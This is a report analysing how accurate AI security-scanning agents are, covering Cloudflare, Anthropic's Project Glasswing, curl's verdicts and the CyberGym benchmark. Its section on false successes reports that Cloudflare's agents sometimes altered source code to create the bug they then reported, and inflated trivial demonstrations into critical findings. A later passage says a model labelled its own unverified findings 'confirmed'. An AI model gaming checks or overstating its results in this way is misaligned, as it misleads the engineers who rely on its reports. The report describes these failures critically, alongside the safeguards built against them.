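A failed test may only mean that the agent couldn't build the right conditions, because some real flaws are very hard to trigger. Bajaj and colleagues report that their agent needed several hours and many failed attempts to prove a timing flaw in the Linux kernel. To demonstrate a flaw in Apple's kernel, an agent had to write its own version of one side of a complicated network protocol.

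### False successes at Cloudflare

A test can also run successfully without revealing a real vulnerability. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code so that an attack would work, then reported the bug they had created. Others proved something trivial, such as that a function designed to execute commands does so, and called it a critical vulnerability. In other cases, the attack worked but posed no threat because it gave the attacker nothing they didn't already have.

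Cloudflare requires each hunter to begin its report by stating who the attacker is and what boundary the flaw lets them cross. This eliminates findings such as "a user who can write to the database can write to the database". The proof must be a test that runs on the original code, so a hunter can't make it pass by editing the program. A separate validator then has only the job of trying to disprove the finding, and it can't file findings of its own.

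Each confirmed finding also needs a proposed patch. A later stage checks that the test fails before the patch is applied and passes afterward. This ties the test to a particular piece of code, which makes a trivial demonstration harder to pass off as a bug. Passing the test doesn't show that the patch is good. Cloudflare warns that a model can fix a security flaw while breaking an unrelated feature, so a person reviews every patch.

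A model describes the attacker, and a model decides whether that description is believable. If both make the same mistake about how the company uses the software, a false finding with a working test can still pass the rules. Cloudflare relies on its second system to catch these cases by checking how each service is actually set up.

### Why memory errors are the easy case

For memory errors, AddressSanitizer makes much of this judgement unnecessary. The agent either produces an input that triggers an AddressSanitizer error or fails to, and anyone can rerun the input.

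Carlini and colleagues claim that the tool separates real bugs from imaginary ones perfectly. Their main evidence is 112 reports that Anthropic sent to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, after a search with Claude Opus 4.6. All 112 turned out to be real bugs.

The result is more impressive because of how Anthropic submitted the reports. Three of its researchers had checked the first bug by hand, and by the time they reported it, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without checking each one, so the crash was probably the main evidence for many of the reports. The sample is still fairly small. If each report had a 2.6% chance of being false, all 112 would still be correct about one time in 20.

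"Real" here means that the bug existed. Only 22 of the bugs, or about one in five, were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high-severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that Mozilla had fixed more than 100 of the bugs. The fixes are useful, but a crash detector can't tell a security flaw from an ordinary bug, so a person or another agent still has to do that.

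A crash can also come from the test rather than from a bug in the program being tested. Software libraries often have rules about how other programs may use them, and a test that breaks those rules can cause a crash. *MASFuzzer* (2026) describes a tool that writes tests for libraries. Of the 43 different crashes the tool found, 27 came from misuse. Developers disagreed about who should prevent some of these. The developers of an image library wanted to guard against missing input, while those of a subtitle library thought the programs using it should avoid the problem.

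An agent can sort out many of these cases by reading the library's documentation. In *FuzzAgent* (2026), 20% of the crashes reported after automated sorting were false positives, compared with 94% to more than 99% for three other tools. Its researchers caught 20 mistakes themselves. In 12 of them, the agent had not found the rule that the test broke, and in the other 8 it had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Firefox crashes are easier to judge because the browser should handle any page that a website sends, so bad input is less often a valid explanation.

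A crash detector such as AddressSanitizer can also miss a memory flaw. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gives two examples. In Firefox, one part of the browser could change text while another part was reading it. AddressSanitizer reported nothing when the researchers ran the code involved, and they identified the flaw by comparing the source with the later fix. FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, read past the end of the intended data but stayed inside an oversized block of memory. A validator that accepted only candidates confirmed by AddressSanitizer would reject both flaws.

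### Flaws without a crash detector

A crash detector can't detect that a website is showing one customer another customer's invoice. A tool would need a rule for who is allowed to see which invoice, and the developers may never have written that rule down. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview is good at working out what code is meant to do, but acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect check when they move from memory errors to logic bugs.

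People can write a reliable test for a vulnerability if they know beforehand what counts as a successful attack. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) uses purpose-written tests for flaws in permissions and web applications. Its researchers repeated the attacks by hand in 100 cases that the tests had marked as vulnerable, and all 100 vulnerabilities were real. They had built the scenarios themselves, so they knew exactly what a successful attack would achieve. An agent searching unfamiliar code has to work that out first, and may get it wrong.

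*OpenAnt* (2026) describes a more general approach, in which a model plays an attacker who has only a web browser, with no administrator's password or access to the server. For each suspected flaw, the model writes out each step of an attack and whether that step is possible. It must try several kinds of attack before concluding that the code is safe, because early versions tried only one and often missed flaws. The attack must also harm someone other than the attacker, which excludes flaws that only let users damage their own accounts. These limits should remove many unrealistic findings, but they also exclude attackers who already have some access to the server, and the verdict still depends on the model's judgment.

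Comparing two runs of a test can sometimes provide evidence of a flaw without a crash. One of AnyPoC's proofs showed that Firefox took 165 milliseconds to repeat a simple calculation on one number and 5 milliseconds on another. Both results were correct, but the difference in time exposed a mistake in how the browser speeds up code. A comparison may also reveal a permission flaw if a file's owner and a stranger send the same request and both receive the file.

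Someone still has to decide whether the reported behaviour is wrong. Developers told Zhao and colleagues that two of the bugs they had reported were intended behaviour, although the developers improved the documentation in response. No test could have settled those cases, because the disagreement was about what the program should do.

### Real flaws that validators dismiss

Stricter checks also reject more real flaws. A later version of MDASH solved 96.5% of the 1,507 tasks in the CyberGym benchmark, and Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* traces each of the 52 failures to a stage. In 8, the scan stage didn't find the intended flaw. In 10, it found the flaw but the validation stage rejected it as false. In the other 34, the flaw passed validation but the prove stage couldn't produce a working proof of concept.

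Ten false rejections in 1,507 tasks is a very low rate, but every task contains a real flaw and comes with a description of it. A validator that approved nearly everything would also have a low rate, so the figure is of little use without a matching test on false candidates.

Validators can reject a correct finding if the scan stage describes it too vaguely. In one case, the scan stage correctly reported that the program might use memory after releasing it, but described this only as a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code" released the memory. The validators found no path by which that could happen and rejected the finding. When Microsoft used newer models for the search, GPT-5.5 identified the line that released the memory, which gave the validators something specific to check. With the newer models, MDASH solved 19 of the 52 tasks it had previously failed. Microsoft mainly credits clearer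 and more precise findings from the scan stage, so a better finder can also reduce false rejections.

A system that discarded every finding without a working proof would lose all the flaws behind the 34 failures at the prove stage. Some programs accept only complicated files, such as fonts or PDFs, and the agents couldn't build a valid file that reached the flaw. In other cases the proof worked on MDASH's own copy of the program but not on the benchmark's, because the two copies were set up differently. Cloudflare has a rule that discards findings without a working proof, although its records also include a category for plausible findings that someone needs to reproduce by hand.

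AnyPoC's strictness leads it to reject more true reports. It rejected 28 of the 96 true reports with Claude Code and 33 with Codex. Of the 48 true reports from people, it rejected 19 (40%) with Claude Code and 21 (44%) with Codex. In some of these cases, the agent may have judged the report true but failed to build a proof. AnyPoC returns the same answer when the agent judges a report false, so a user can't tell which rejected reports deserve another look.

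*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on false rejections. It tested agents as filters for the alarms that static analysis tools raise. Four such tools were run on the OWASP Benchmark, which contains 1,415 small Java programs with a flaw and 1,325 safe ones. At least one tool raised an alarm on 98.3% of the safe programs. In a typical false alarm, a program stores an attacker's text and some harmless text in the same table but uses only the harmless text, and the tools can't tell which text it uses.

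Xiong and Zhang then used three agent frameworks, each with three different models, to decide which alarms were real. The best combination was SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, which left alarms on only 6.3% of the safe programs. The same model without a framework, answering in one go, left alarms on 23.0% of them. GPT-5 also did better with SWE-agent, but DeepSeek Chat did slightly worse with each of the three frameworks than without one.

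A validator can stray from the alarm it was asked to check. In 145 cases, DeepSeek correctly dismissed the alarm when answering in a single response but called the program vulnerable when working as an agent in SWE-agent. It had often noticed a different weakness, such as an error message that revealed too much, and counted that as confirmation. Cloudflare's ban on validators filing their own findings guards against this.

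The best combination was much less reliable on the programs that really had flaws. It dismissed 314 of the 1,411 it finished examining, or 22%. Almost none of these were injection flaws, in which an attacker's text ends up as part of a command. It dismissed about 1% of the flaws that let an attacker alter a database query and 2% of those that let one run system commands. The rates were far higher for weak encryption (77%), weak hashing, a way of scrambling data such as passwords (85%), and the mixing of trusted and untrusted data (77%). An agent can trace an injection flaw through the code step by step, but to recognize weak encryption it has to know which methods are no longer safe. Xiong and Zhang found that even then it may dismiss the problem as only a question of good practice.

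Another test used 50 alarms from real Java projects. GPT-5 in the OpenHands framework caught 93.3% of the false alarms, the highest share of any combination, but it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real flaws in the runs it completed. DeepSeek in the same framework dismissed none of the 19 real flaws but caught only 12 of the 31 false alarms.

A third test used 50 alarms from C and C++ projects, with flaws that developers had fixed after Claude's training data ended. SWE-agent with Claude identified 21 of the 22 false alarms and dismissed only 1 of the 28 real flaws. Claude answering in a single response identified only 8 of the false alarms, whether or not Xiong and Zhang gave it the files that the agent had opened. The agent did better because it could look for evidence step by step. When Xiong and Zhang stopped it from opening other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%.

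Xiong and Zhang conclude that warnings shouldn't be suppressed automatically by agents, especially for the kinds of flaw that agents often dismiss. Based on their figures, a team could reasonably let an agent close warnings about injection but have a person review those about encryption.

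## How many reported findings prove real in practice

Xiong and Zhang could mark an agent right or wrong because they already knew which alarms were real. Nobody has those answers for software in everyday use, so whether a finding counts as real is a matter of judgment. Findings are usually checked with a model first, then perhaps by a hired expert, and finally by the people who maintain the code. These checks often give different results, so a success rate means little unless you know which of them it is based on.

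### Cloudflare's own count

Cloudflare reports that its staged workflow had produced 20,799 candidate findings by June 2026, of which about 12,057 (58%) survived validation. The other 42% weren't all false, since some were duplicates and others looked plausible but needed a person to reproduce them. Cloudflare also has its hunters over-report small weaknesses that an attacker might combine, so it expects to discard many findings.

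The remaining findings went to the second system, which uses a different model. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. An agent removed 5,442 as duplicates of other findings or of existing tickets, and the system set aside another 1,154 that belonged to the wrong repository or posed little risk. That left 7,245 for engineering teams to fix.

Excluding duplicates, the second system passed 7,245 of 8,399 findings, or 86%. This is closer to a precision figure than the 35% from dividing 7,245 by 20,799, though a model still judged the findings. The 35% isn't the harness's precision because the 7,245 includes findings from the other harness, and a duplicate may well be a real flaw that the system already had on record.

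Passing these checks is good evidence that a vulnerability is real, since each finding needs a test that works on the original code. It isn't independent confirmation, because Cloudflare built both systems and decided what they should treat as a threat. The second system also gets its information about a service's setup from the company's wiki, tickets and configuration files. If those are wrong about who can access the service, even a different model can come to the wrong conclusion. The engineers who own the code are better able to notice such errors, but Cloudflare doesn't say how many of the 7,245 findings they accepted.

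In May, Anthropic reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high-severity or critical. Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic didn't give the rate.

### Project Glasswing in May 2026

That report came from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had models as capable as Mythos Preview. About 50 partners searched their own systems and together counted more than 10,000 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities. Anthropic searched over 1,000 open-source projects and paid outside experts to check some of the results.

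Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gives figures for open-source software as of May 22. Mythos Preview estimated that it had found 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid and 165 false. They confirmed 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) as high or critical, and the other 493 valid findings were less serious than the model had rated them.

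Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and expected nearly 3,900 high-severity or critical flaws. That estimate may be too high because the firms did not assess a random sample. Anthropic's policy was to send its reviewers the most severe findings first, so the rest may contain more doubtful cases.

The model's severity ratings had looked much more accurate a month earlier. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and given the same rating in 89% of cases and a rating within one level in 98%. By May, only 69% of the valid findings that the model had rated high or critical kept a rating in that range. The gap is too big to be sampling error, but the two groups of reports may have differed in other ways.

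Maintainers rated findings as less severe than Claude did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared ratings for findings that both had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers know how people use their software, which may not be clear to a model from the code. They also have a reason to prefer lower ratings, since a critical flaw means dropping other work. Even so, a company deciding what to fix first shouldn't rely on the model's rating alone.

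### What the November figures mean

Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard. The table compares the May figures with those of November 2, for findings of every severity. The May figures come from Anthropic's update, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic: Mythos Detected 23,000 Potential Vulnerabilities* (2026) and a copy of the dashboard's text on the website of Openwall (2026), an open-source security project. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

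| Step | May 22 | November 2 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | Claude |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | Anthropic and the security firms |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) | The security firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | Anthropic and the security firms |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | The maintainers |

The 94.2% figure covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms had reviewed, so we can infer little from it about the other 31,590. It also doesn't apply to most of the reports that maintainers received. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly, without an outside check, and warns that these may contain false positives. The other 1,862 came through the firms, so thousands of findings that the firms judged valid had not reached maintainers that way. Anthropic says limited capacity has delayed the reporting of many confirmed bugs.

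Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone sorted it. A finding counts as valid if a firm confirms it is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The maintainer might not fix it because the flaw lies in code that nobody can normally reach, or because the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack. Maintainers had "acknowledged" 3,635 findings, which means only that they had replied.

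Anthropic considers patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of valid findings, although they take time. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the findings reported to them, up from 6% in May. An unpatched finding isn't necessarily false. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough.

### Withdrawn and duplicate findings

Anthropic also keeps a ledger of every finding it has reported or plans to report. When Garrity examined it in September, it listed 202 findings as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2 as duplicates. Garrity questioned the 91.4% true positive rate that Anthropic claimed at the time, because Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed.

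A withdrawn entry may be a mistake, but Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the finding repeats a known issue or when an edit to its details creates a new entry. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 419 withdrawals by November. Even if every one was a false positive that the firms had wrongly confirmed, the headline rate would still be about 88%, down from 94.2%.

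Duplicates are a bigger problem for the totals. Their number rose from 2 in September to more than 1,650 in November. In its ledger, Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate if it turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. It removed these from its reporting totals, so some of the totals fell between October and November. VulnCheck takes the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but that is not what the label means. Distinct flaws are hard to count, and Cloudflare needed special agents to deal with the same problem.

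The evidence that delays waste effort is stronger. Garrity found 18 cases in which the maintainer had released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw. In June, VulnCheck had pointed to a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another security company, AISLE, found and helped fix well before Anthropic's report.

Some of the numbers also don't match. In November the dashboard listed 629 findings as patched, but VulnCheck counted only 217 marked as fixed in the ledger. The mismatch doesn't always favour Anthropic, since VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work, while the dashboard listed only 230. VulnCheck knew of attackers using two of the 442. That small number is fair evidence against the more alarming claims about these flaws, but a poor measure of whether they were real, because flaws are reported so that they can be fixed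 before anyone uses them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic withholds the details because attackers could use an unpatched flaw. Withholding them is the usual practice in the industry, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the totals.

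The ledger partly fixes this. For each entry, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details of the finding. Once the time allowed for a fix has passed, it publishes the details, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. A match proves that Anthropic didn't change the details after publishing the hash, but someone still has to test whether the flaw is real.

### Curl's experience

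The maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data, have published more about their verdicts than most. Their first report from Mythos Preview, in May 2026, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that curl's security team spent several hours reviewing the list and accepted one, with low severity. Of the other four, three were limitations that curl's documentation already explains and one was an ordinary bug.

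Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, was amused that the model had labeled its own findings "confirmed". According to the report, subagents read the files, and the main session then checked each finding by rereading the source code. This was a weaker check than in Anthropic's usual harness, where the agent runs the program to test suspected bugs. The scan found no memory errors, so there was nothing for a crash detector to confirm.

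A larger test came in November. The month before, Anthropic had launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends participating projects reports "that have not undergone human review" (Anthropic, *OSS Scanner*, 2026). It launched the service because people couldn't check Anthropic's findings fast enough. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports a backlog of over 29,000 candidates, of which Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000.

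Curl joined and received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was completely wrong, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described real problems, but only 11% of the 45 described vulnerabilities, while 80% described ordinary bugs. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but that bugs were labeled as vulnerabilities far too readily. The verdicts also reflect a recent change at curl, which had raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities because it was receiving so many reports. Earlier in the year, about 43% of the vulnerability reports it received turned out to be ordinary bugs.

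The count doesn't measure how much a single finding can matter. In September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine, although Stenberg thinks an attack would rarely succeed. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that curl had rated high severity. Most maintainers would accept a fair number of trivial reports to learn about one flaw this serious.

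### How 94% and 11% can both be right

Part of the gap arises because Anthropic and curl count different things. Anthropic's rate includes real flaws that a maintainer won't treat as security problems, and many of curl's 36 ordinary bugs could be flaws of this kind. Of curl's 45 reports, 91% described real problems, which is close to Anthropic's 94.2%, although the firms hadn't reviewed curl's reports.

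A combined rate can also hide a project with poor results. If all five of curl's first findings had been among the 6,376 the firms reviewed, the four rejections would have changed the overall rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Results vary between projects. The maintainer of radare2, for example, found no false positives in 372 reports from Anthropic's service.

Previous searching also lowers precision, because the same validator is less precise when fewer of its candidates are real. Before the first Mythos scan, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and ordinary fuzzers had tested it for years. This earlier work left fewer flaws to find, but a tool could still misread the code in just as many ways.

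Bad luck is a less convincing explanation. If each of the five findings had independently had a 90% chance of being valid, four or more would be wrong in only about one in 2,000 scans. But findings from one session aren't independent. A model that overlooks curl's documented behavior can easily make the same mistake three times, which may have happened here.

### What the searches miss

None of these figures measures recall, and Cloudflare calls any such number for real software speculative.

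Empty results for curl proved misleading. In late August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and filed 29 reports. Within days the curl team had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all low-severity, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Three weeks after the empty result, Anthropic's scanner found the high-severity flaw. Similarly, Mythos had found one vulnerability in May, and curl's next release fixed 18, as SecurityWeek reported in *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

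Stanislav Fort, who works for AISLE, presents the result as a six-to-zero win for its system. The count is sound because curl's team made the decisions. Stenberg (2026) also confirms in *A curl audit by Aisle* that AISLE has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than anyone else. But he credits a "team of skilled humans" as well as the software, and Fort doesn't say how much either side spent. The result is good evidence that a second tool is worth running, but weaker evidence about why AISLE's system did better.

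The same tool gives different results each time, because an agent that starts by reading a different file or tries a different idea may end up in another part of the program. Suppose a scanner has a 50% chance of finding each flaw in any one run. Three runs will together find 87.5% of the flaws, but only 12.5% will turn up in all three. So even with no false positives, only one in seven of the flaws found would appear in every run.

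*AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports a test by Contrast Security, which sells tools for protecting running applications. Three AI scanners run on the same code agreed on 5% of findings, and one scanner run three times reproduced 17% of its own. If the 17% means findings that appeared in all three runs, it is about what you would expect from a scanner that finds each flaw slightly more than half the time. That fits Cloudflare's experience that a single run of its original skill found about half of what several runs found.

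The 5% agreement rate is harder to interpret. Three scanners would agree about that often if each had a one-in-three chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the others. They would also agree about that often if each found all 10 real flaws in the code and reported 63 false ones that the others didn't. The rate is therefore consistent with both poor and perfect recall. It also depends on how Contrast decided that two findings were the same, and it comes from one codebase. The survey's cost figures are more worrying if they hold elsewhere. Scanning 2 million lines of code cost about $315, and sorting through the findings cost about $128,000.

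The overlap between two searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. If one search finds 40 real flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are the same, the second search found 30% of the flaws in the first. If it also found 30% of all flaws, there are about 100. But both searches are likely to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. False findings left in the results make the estimate too high.

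### What a fair comparison would need

Hardly any of these figures help in choosing between a staged workflow and an open-ended agent. Cloudflare's numbers cover one staged workflow, with no other system for comparison. Anthropic's dashboard combines several models and doesn't separate results by harness. The curl reports come closest to a fair comparison because the same maintainers judged them all, but the tools differed in their models, budgets, staff and dates. Later tools also have to search code in which the easier flaws, found by earlier tools, have already been fixed.

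A fair test in the field would give both designs the same model and the same version of each program, and run them at the same time. It would run each design several times on every program. The budget would have to include the hours people spend checking findings, because a design that uses few resources to search may create more of that work. The programs should include some that other tools have already searched thoroughly and some that they haven't, as well as flaws that don't cause crashes.

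Maintainers or paid experts would judge the findings without knowing which design produced them. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a bug, a vulnerability and a duplicate, and record each separately. They should also check a sample of the candidates each system rejected, since this is the only way to see how many real flaws its validators discarded. Planted flaws, or real ones the test's organisers had kept secret, would give at least a partial measure of recall.

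The test would have to be large if the designs had similar precision. The organisers would need about 720 judged findings from each design to have an 80% chance of telling a precision of 90% from one of 94%, and more if findings from the same program tend to be right or wrong together. About 90 from each would be enough to tell 50% from 70%. At curl, 45 reports kept the maintainers busy for days, and nearly two weeks after the reports arrived they still hadn't dealt with 11 of the bugs.

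## Whether better models make elaborate workflows unnecessary

A field test of that size would take months, and newer models would probably come out before it finished. Builders disagree about how those models will affect their designs. Carlini and the Ptaceks expect stronger models to take over more of the planning and checking that harnesses do now. Microsoft expects a good harness to keep improving the results from any model, because customers keep their plugins and settings when they switch to a better one. Both views could be partly right, since a harness does several jobs and a better model may make only some of them unnecessary.

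### Microsoft's rebuilt pipeline

In May 2026, MDASH used generally available models to solve 88.45% of the 1,507 tasks in the CyberGym benchmark. The next entry on the leaderboard had 83.1%, which depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* gives as Mythos Preview's score in April. Microsoft took this as a sign that the system around the models contributes a lot to the result.

Its engineers then rebuilt the pipeline without changing the models, and by June the score was 96.5%. Most of the improvement came from the prepare and scan stages. MDASH got better at separating the code under review from code included only for context, and at recognising where untrusted input enters. It also built a more reliable map of which functions call each other, and stopped running specialised agents that were clearly irrelevant to the target.

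The gain looks like eight points, but the two scores probably count different things. The June score includes any crash, even one caused by a flaw that the task wasn't about. In August, Microsoft's Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, announced a version of MDASH with a new, smaller model and gave its score on three measures:

| Measure | What counts as a success | Score |
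|---|---|---|
| Any crash | An input that crashes the program through any flaw | 96% |
| Target, any of several | At least one of the agent's inputs triggers the intended flaw | 90.4% |
| Final submission | The single input that the agent chooses triggers the intended flaw | 86.3% |

If the June system had a similar gap between the first two measures, it reproduced the intended flaw in about 91% of the tasks. Microsoft doesn't say how it counted the May score, but CyberGym's leaderboard that month ranked systems by the share of intended flaws they reproduced. The rebuilt pipeline therefore probably gained two or three percentage points, or about 40 tasks, with the same models.

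MDASH's lead over single models also depends on the measure. Suleyman and Gallot's chart shows it at 95.95%, with four other entries between 83.2% and 85.6%. If those four scores count only intended flaws, the lead over the best of them shrinks from about ten points to five on the second measure, and to less than one on the third. TrendAI (2026), a security vendor, put its own system at about 97% in August, MDASH at 91%, and the models GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 at about 84%. About 30% of TrendAI's proofs used no language model. Systems with many parts therefore seem to beat single models on this benchmark, but the size of the lead depends on the measure and on who reports the scores.

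Small differences between top scores are hard to interpret. depthfirst, which also builds security agents, thinks an improvement from 90% to 95% may come from tuning to the benchmark. Microsoft did use its CyberGym results to guide the rebuild.

Some of the tasks are also faulty. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked all 1,507 and found 338 (22.4%) in which the description, the patch or the program versions didn't properly match the intended flaw. They also examined a run by GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It scored 85.3% on the usual test. An input can pass that test by triggering the wrong flaw, if the fixed version of the program happens to repair that flaw too. When Ding and Wu also required evidence that the input had triggered the intended flaw, the score fell to 78.8%. A language model made many of these judgements, so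 the exact figure is uncertain. GLM-5.3 passed 90% of the tasks without inconsistencies and 69% of the others, which suggests that faulty tasks cause some of the remaining failures on the benchmark.

### Newer models on the tasks MDASH had failed

Microsoft next tried newer models on the 52 tasks that the rebuilt pipeline had failed. With newer OpenAI models in the earlier stages and Claude Opus 4.6 writing the proofs, MDASH solved 19. The engineers then reused the findings from that run and changed only the model that wrote the proofs. GPT-5.5 solved 21 of the 52, and GPT-5.5-Cyber solved 23.

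The model swap at the prove stage is the cleanest part of the test, because all three models worked from the same findings. Their results differed by only two to four tasks, which Microsoft says is not enough to show that one model is consistently better at proofs.

The other results are harder to attribute to a single cause. The rebuild changed several parts of the pipeline at once, so nobody can tell which change helped most. Microsoft ran the newer models only on tasks the old models had failed, so some of their successes may have come from the second attempt alone. If the old models had a 20% chance of solving each of those tasks, running them again would have solved about ten. Microsoft doesn't report such a rerun. Its projected overall scores of 97.8% to 98.1% assume that the newer models would also solve every task the old ones had solved.

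Every run also used all the stages. The test shows that better models improve MDASH, but without a comparison to the same models in a simple harness, it can't show whether the stages are still necessary.

Microsoft's experience gives some support to the view that models will take over part of the harness's work. The company planned to fix the scan stage's vague findings with better instructions and stricter output formats, but the newer models wrote more precise findings anyway.

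### Changing the model and keeping the harness

In its crash test, Anthropic did the reverse of Microsoft's rebuild, changing the model and keeping the same simple harness. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many mild crashes as Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, and the difference was larger for serious crashes. Carlini and colleagues report that each of the older models caused only one crash above the two mildest grades, while Mythos Preview caused more than ten.

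The gaps between models are at least as wide in other harnesses. Anthropic's swarm found more than six times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.8, and in the Windows kernel test, GPT-6 Sol found more than four times as many as Grok 4.7.

Comparing these numbers with the few points that MDASH gained from its rebuild does not show that the model matters far more than the harness. A system that already solves 88% of a benchmark has little room to improve, while a search of real software can turn up two or six times as many flaws. A better comparison would change both the model and the harness in one experiment.

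In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) did this with DeepSec, an open-source harness from Vercel Labs. DeepSec picks out suspicious files by simple pattern matching, has an agent investigate them, and then has the same model recheck each finding in a new session. The target was a real program that passes requests to language models, and its flaws weren't public at the time.

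For four models, Galea Curmi and Wilde changed only what they gave the investigating agent. The agent got either a minimal request, a detailed prompt with a list of flaw types and advice on avoiding false alarms, or the detailed prompt plus a map of how the program's functions connect. The table shows the average number of confirmed security flaws per run.

| Model | Minimal request | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
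|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde's results are the best evidence so far that stronger models need less help. The prompt and map together nearly doubled the number of flaws that Gemma found but made no difference to the number GPT-5.5 found. When they gave serious flaws more weight, the gain was 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5.

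Those four percentages simplify the results somewhat. The detailed prompt by itself helped every model, including GPT-5.5, and adding the map to it helped only Gemma. GLM-5.1's runs with the detailed prompt cost about $71 each, compared with $13 for the minimal request and $24 with the map, so a longer search may explain part of its large gain. Each figure is the average of only two runs, and a model's result could differ by a third between them. Every run also kept the stages that choose files and recheck findings, so even the minimal request ran inside a small workflow.

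A new model may also need a different harness. XBOW, which builds agents for security testing, had to rewrite its prompts before it saw the benefit of Opus 4.7, according to Galea Curmi and Wilde. Microsoft, however, says it can test a new model in MDASH by changing a single setting.

### Repeating Anthropic's discoveries with smaller models

If the harness matters most, a weaker model in a good harness should be able to find the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found. Several people have tried this, and their results depend heavily on how much help the model had in reaching the right code.

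In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models a single function from the FreeBSD operating system and told them that it handled data from the network. The function contained a 17-year-old flaw that Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos Preview's main discoveries. All eight models spotted the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. An old flaw in OpenBSD was harder for them. Only one model worked out the whole problem, and another labeled the code safe.

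*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models had detailed guidance on where to look and what to look for. Fort acknowledges that the test doesn't show small models can find the flaw on their own.

A reader then raised a more damaging problem. One of the models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired function. The original test could not have caught this, because a program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would have had a perfect score. Fort ran six models three times each on the old and repaired code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code but correctly called the repaired code safe in only 6 of 18. Three of the models were wrong about the repaired code every time.

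Fort's *System Over Model* describes a more demanding experiment. AISLE wrote a simple scanner that asks a model for a short briefing on a file, makes a second request to look for flaws, and then uses several more rounds to challenge each finding. The model runs no code and never decides where to look, because the scanner gives it every file in turn. Given the whole FreeBSD file of 1,653 lines, six models found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired file, they wrongly reported that flaw in only one of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20B, which had been wrong about the repaired function every time in the first test, was right every time with the scanner. The extra rounds of checking probably explain much of the improvement, although the score for the repaired file doesn't count false alarms about other parts of it.

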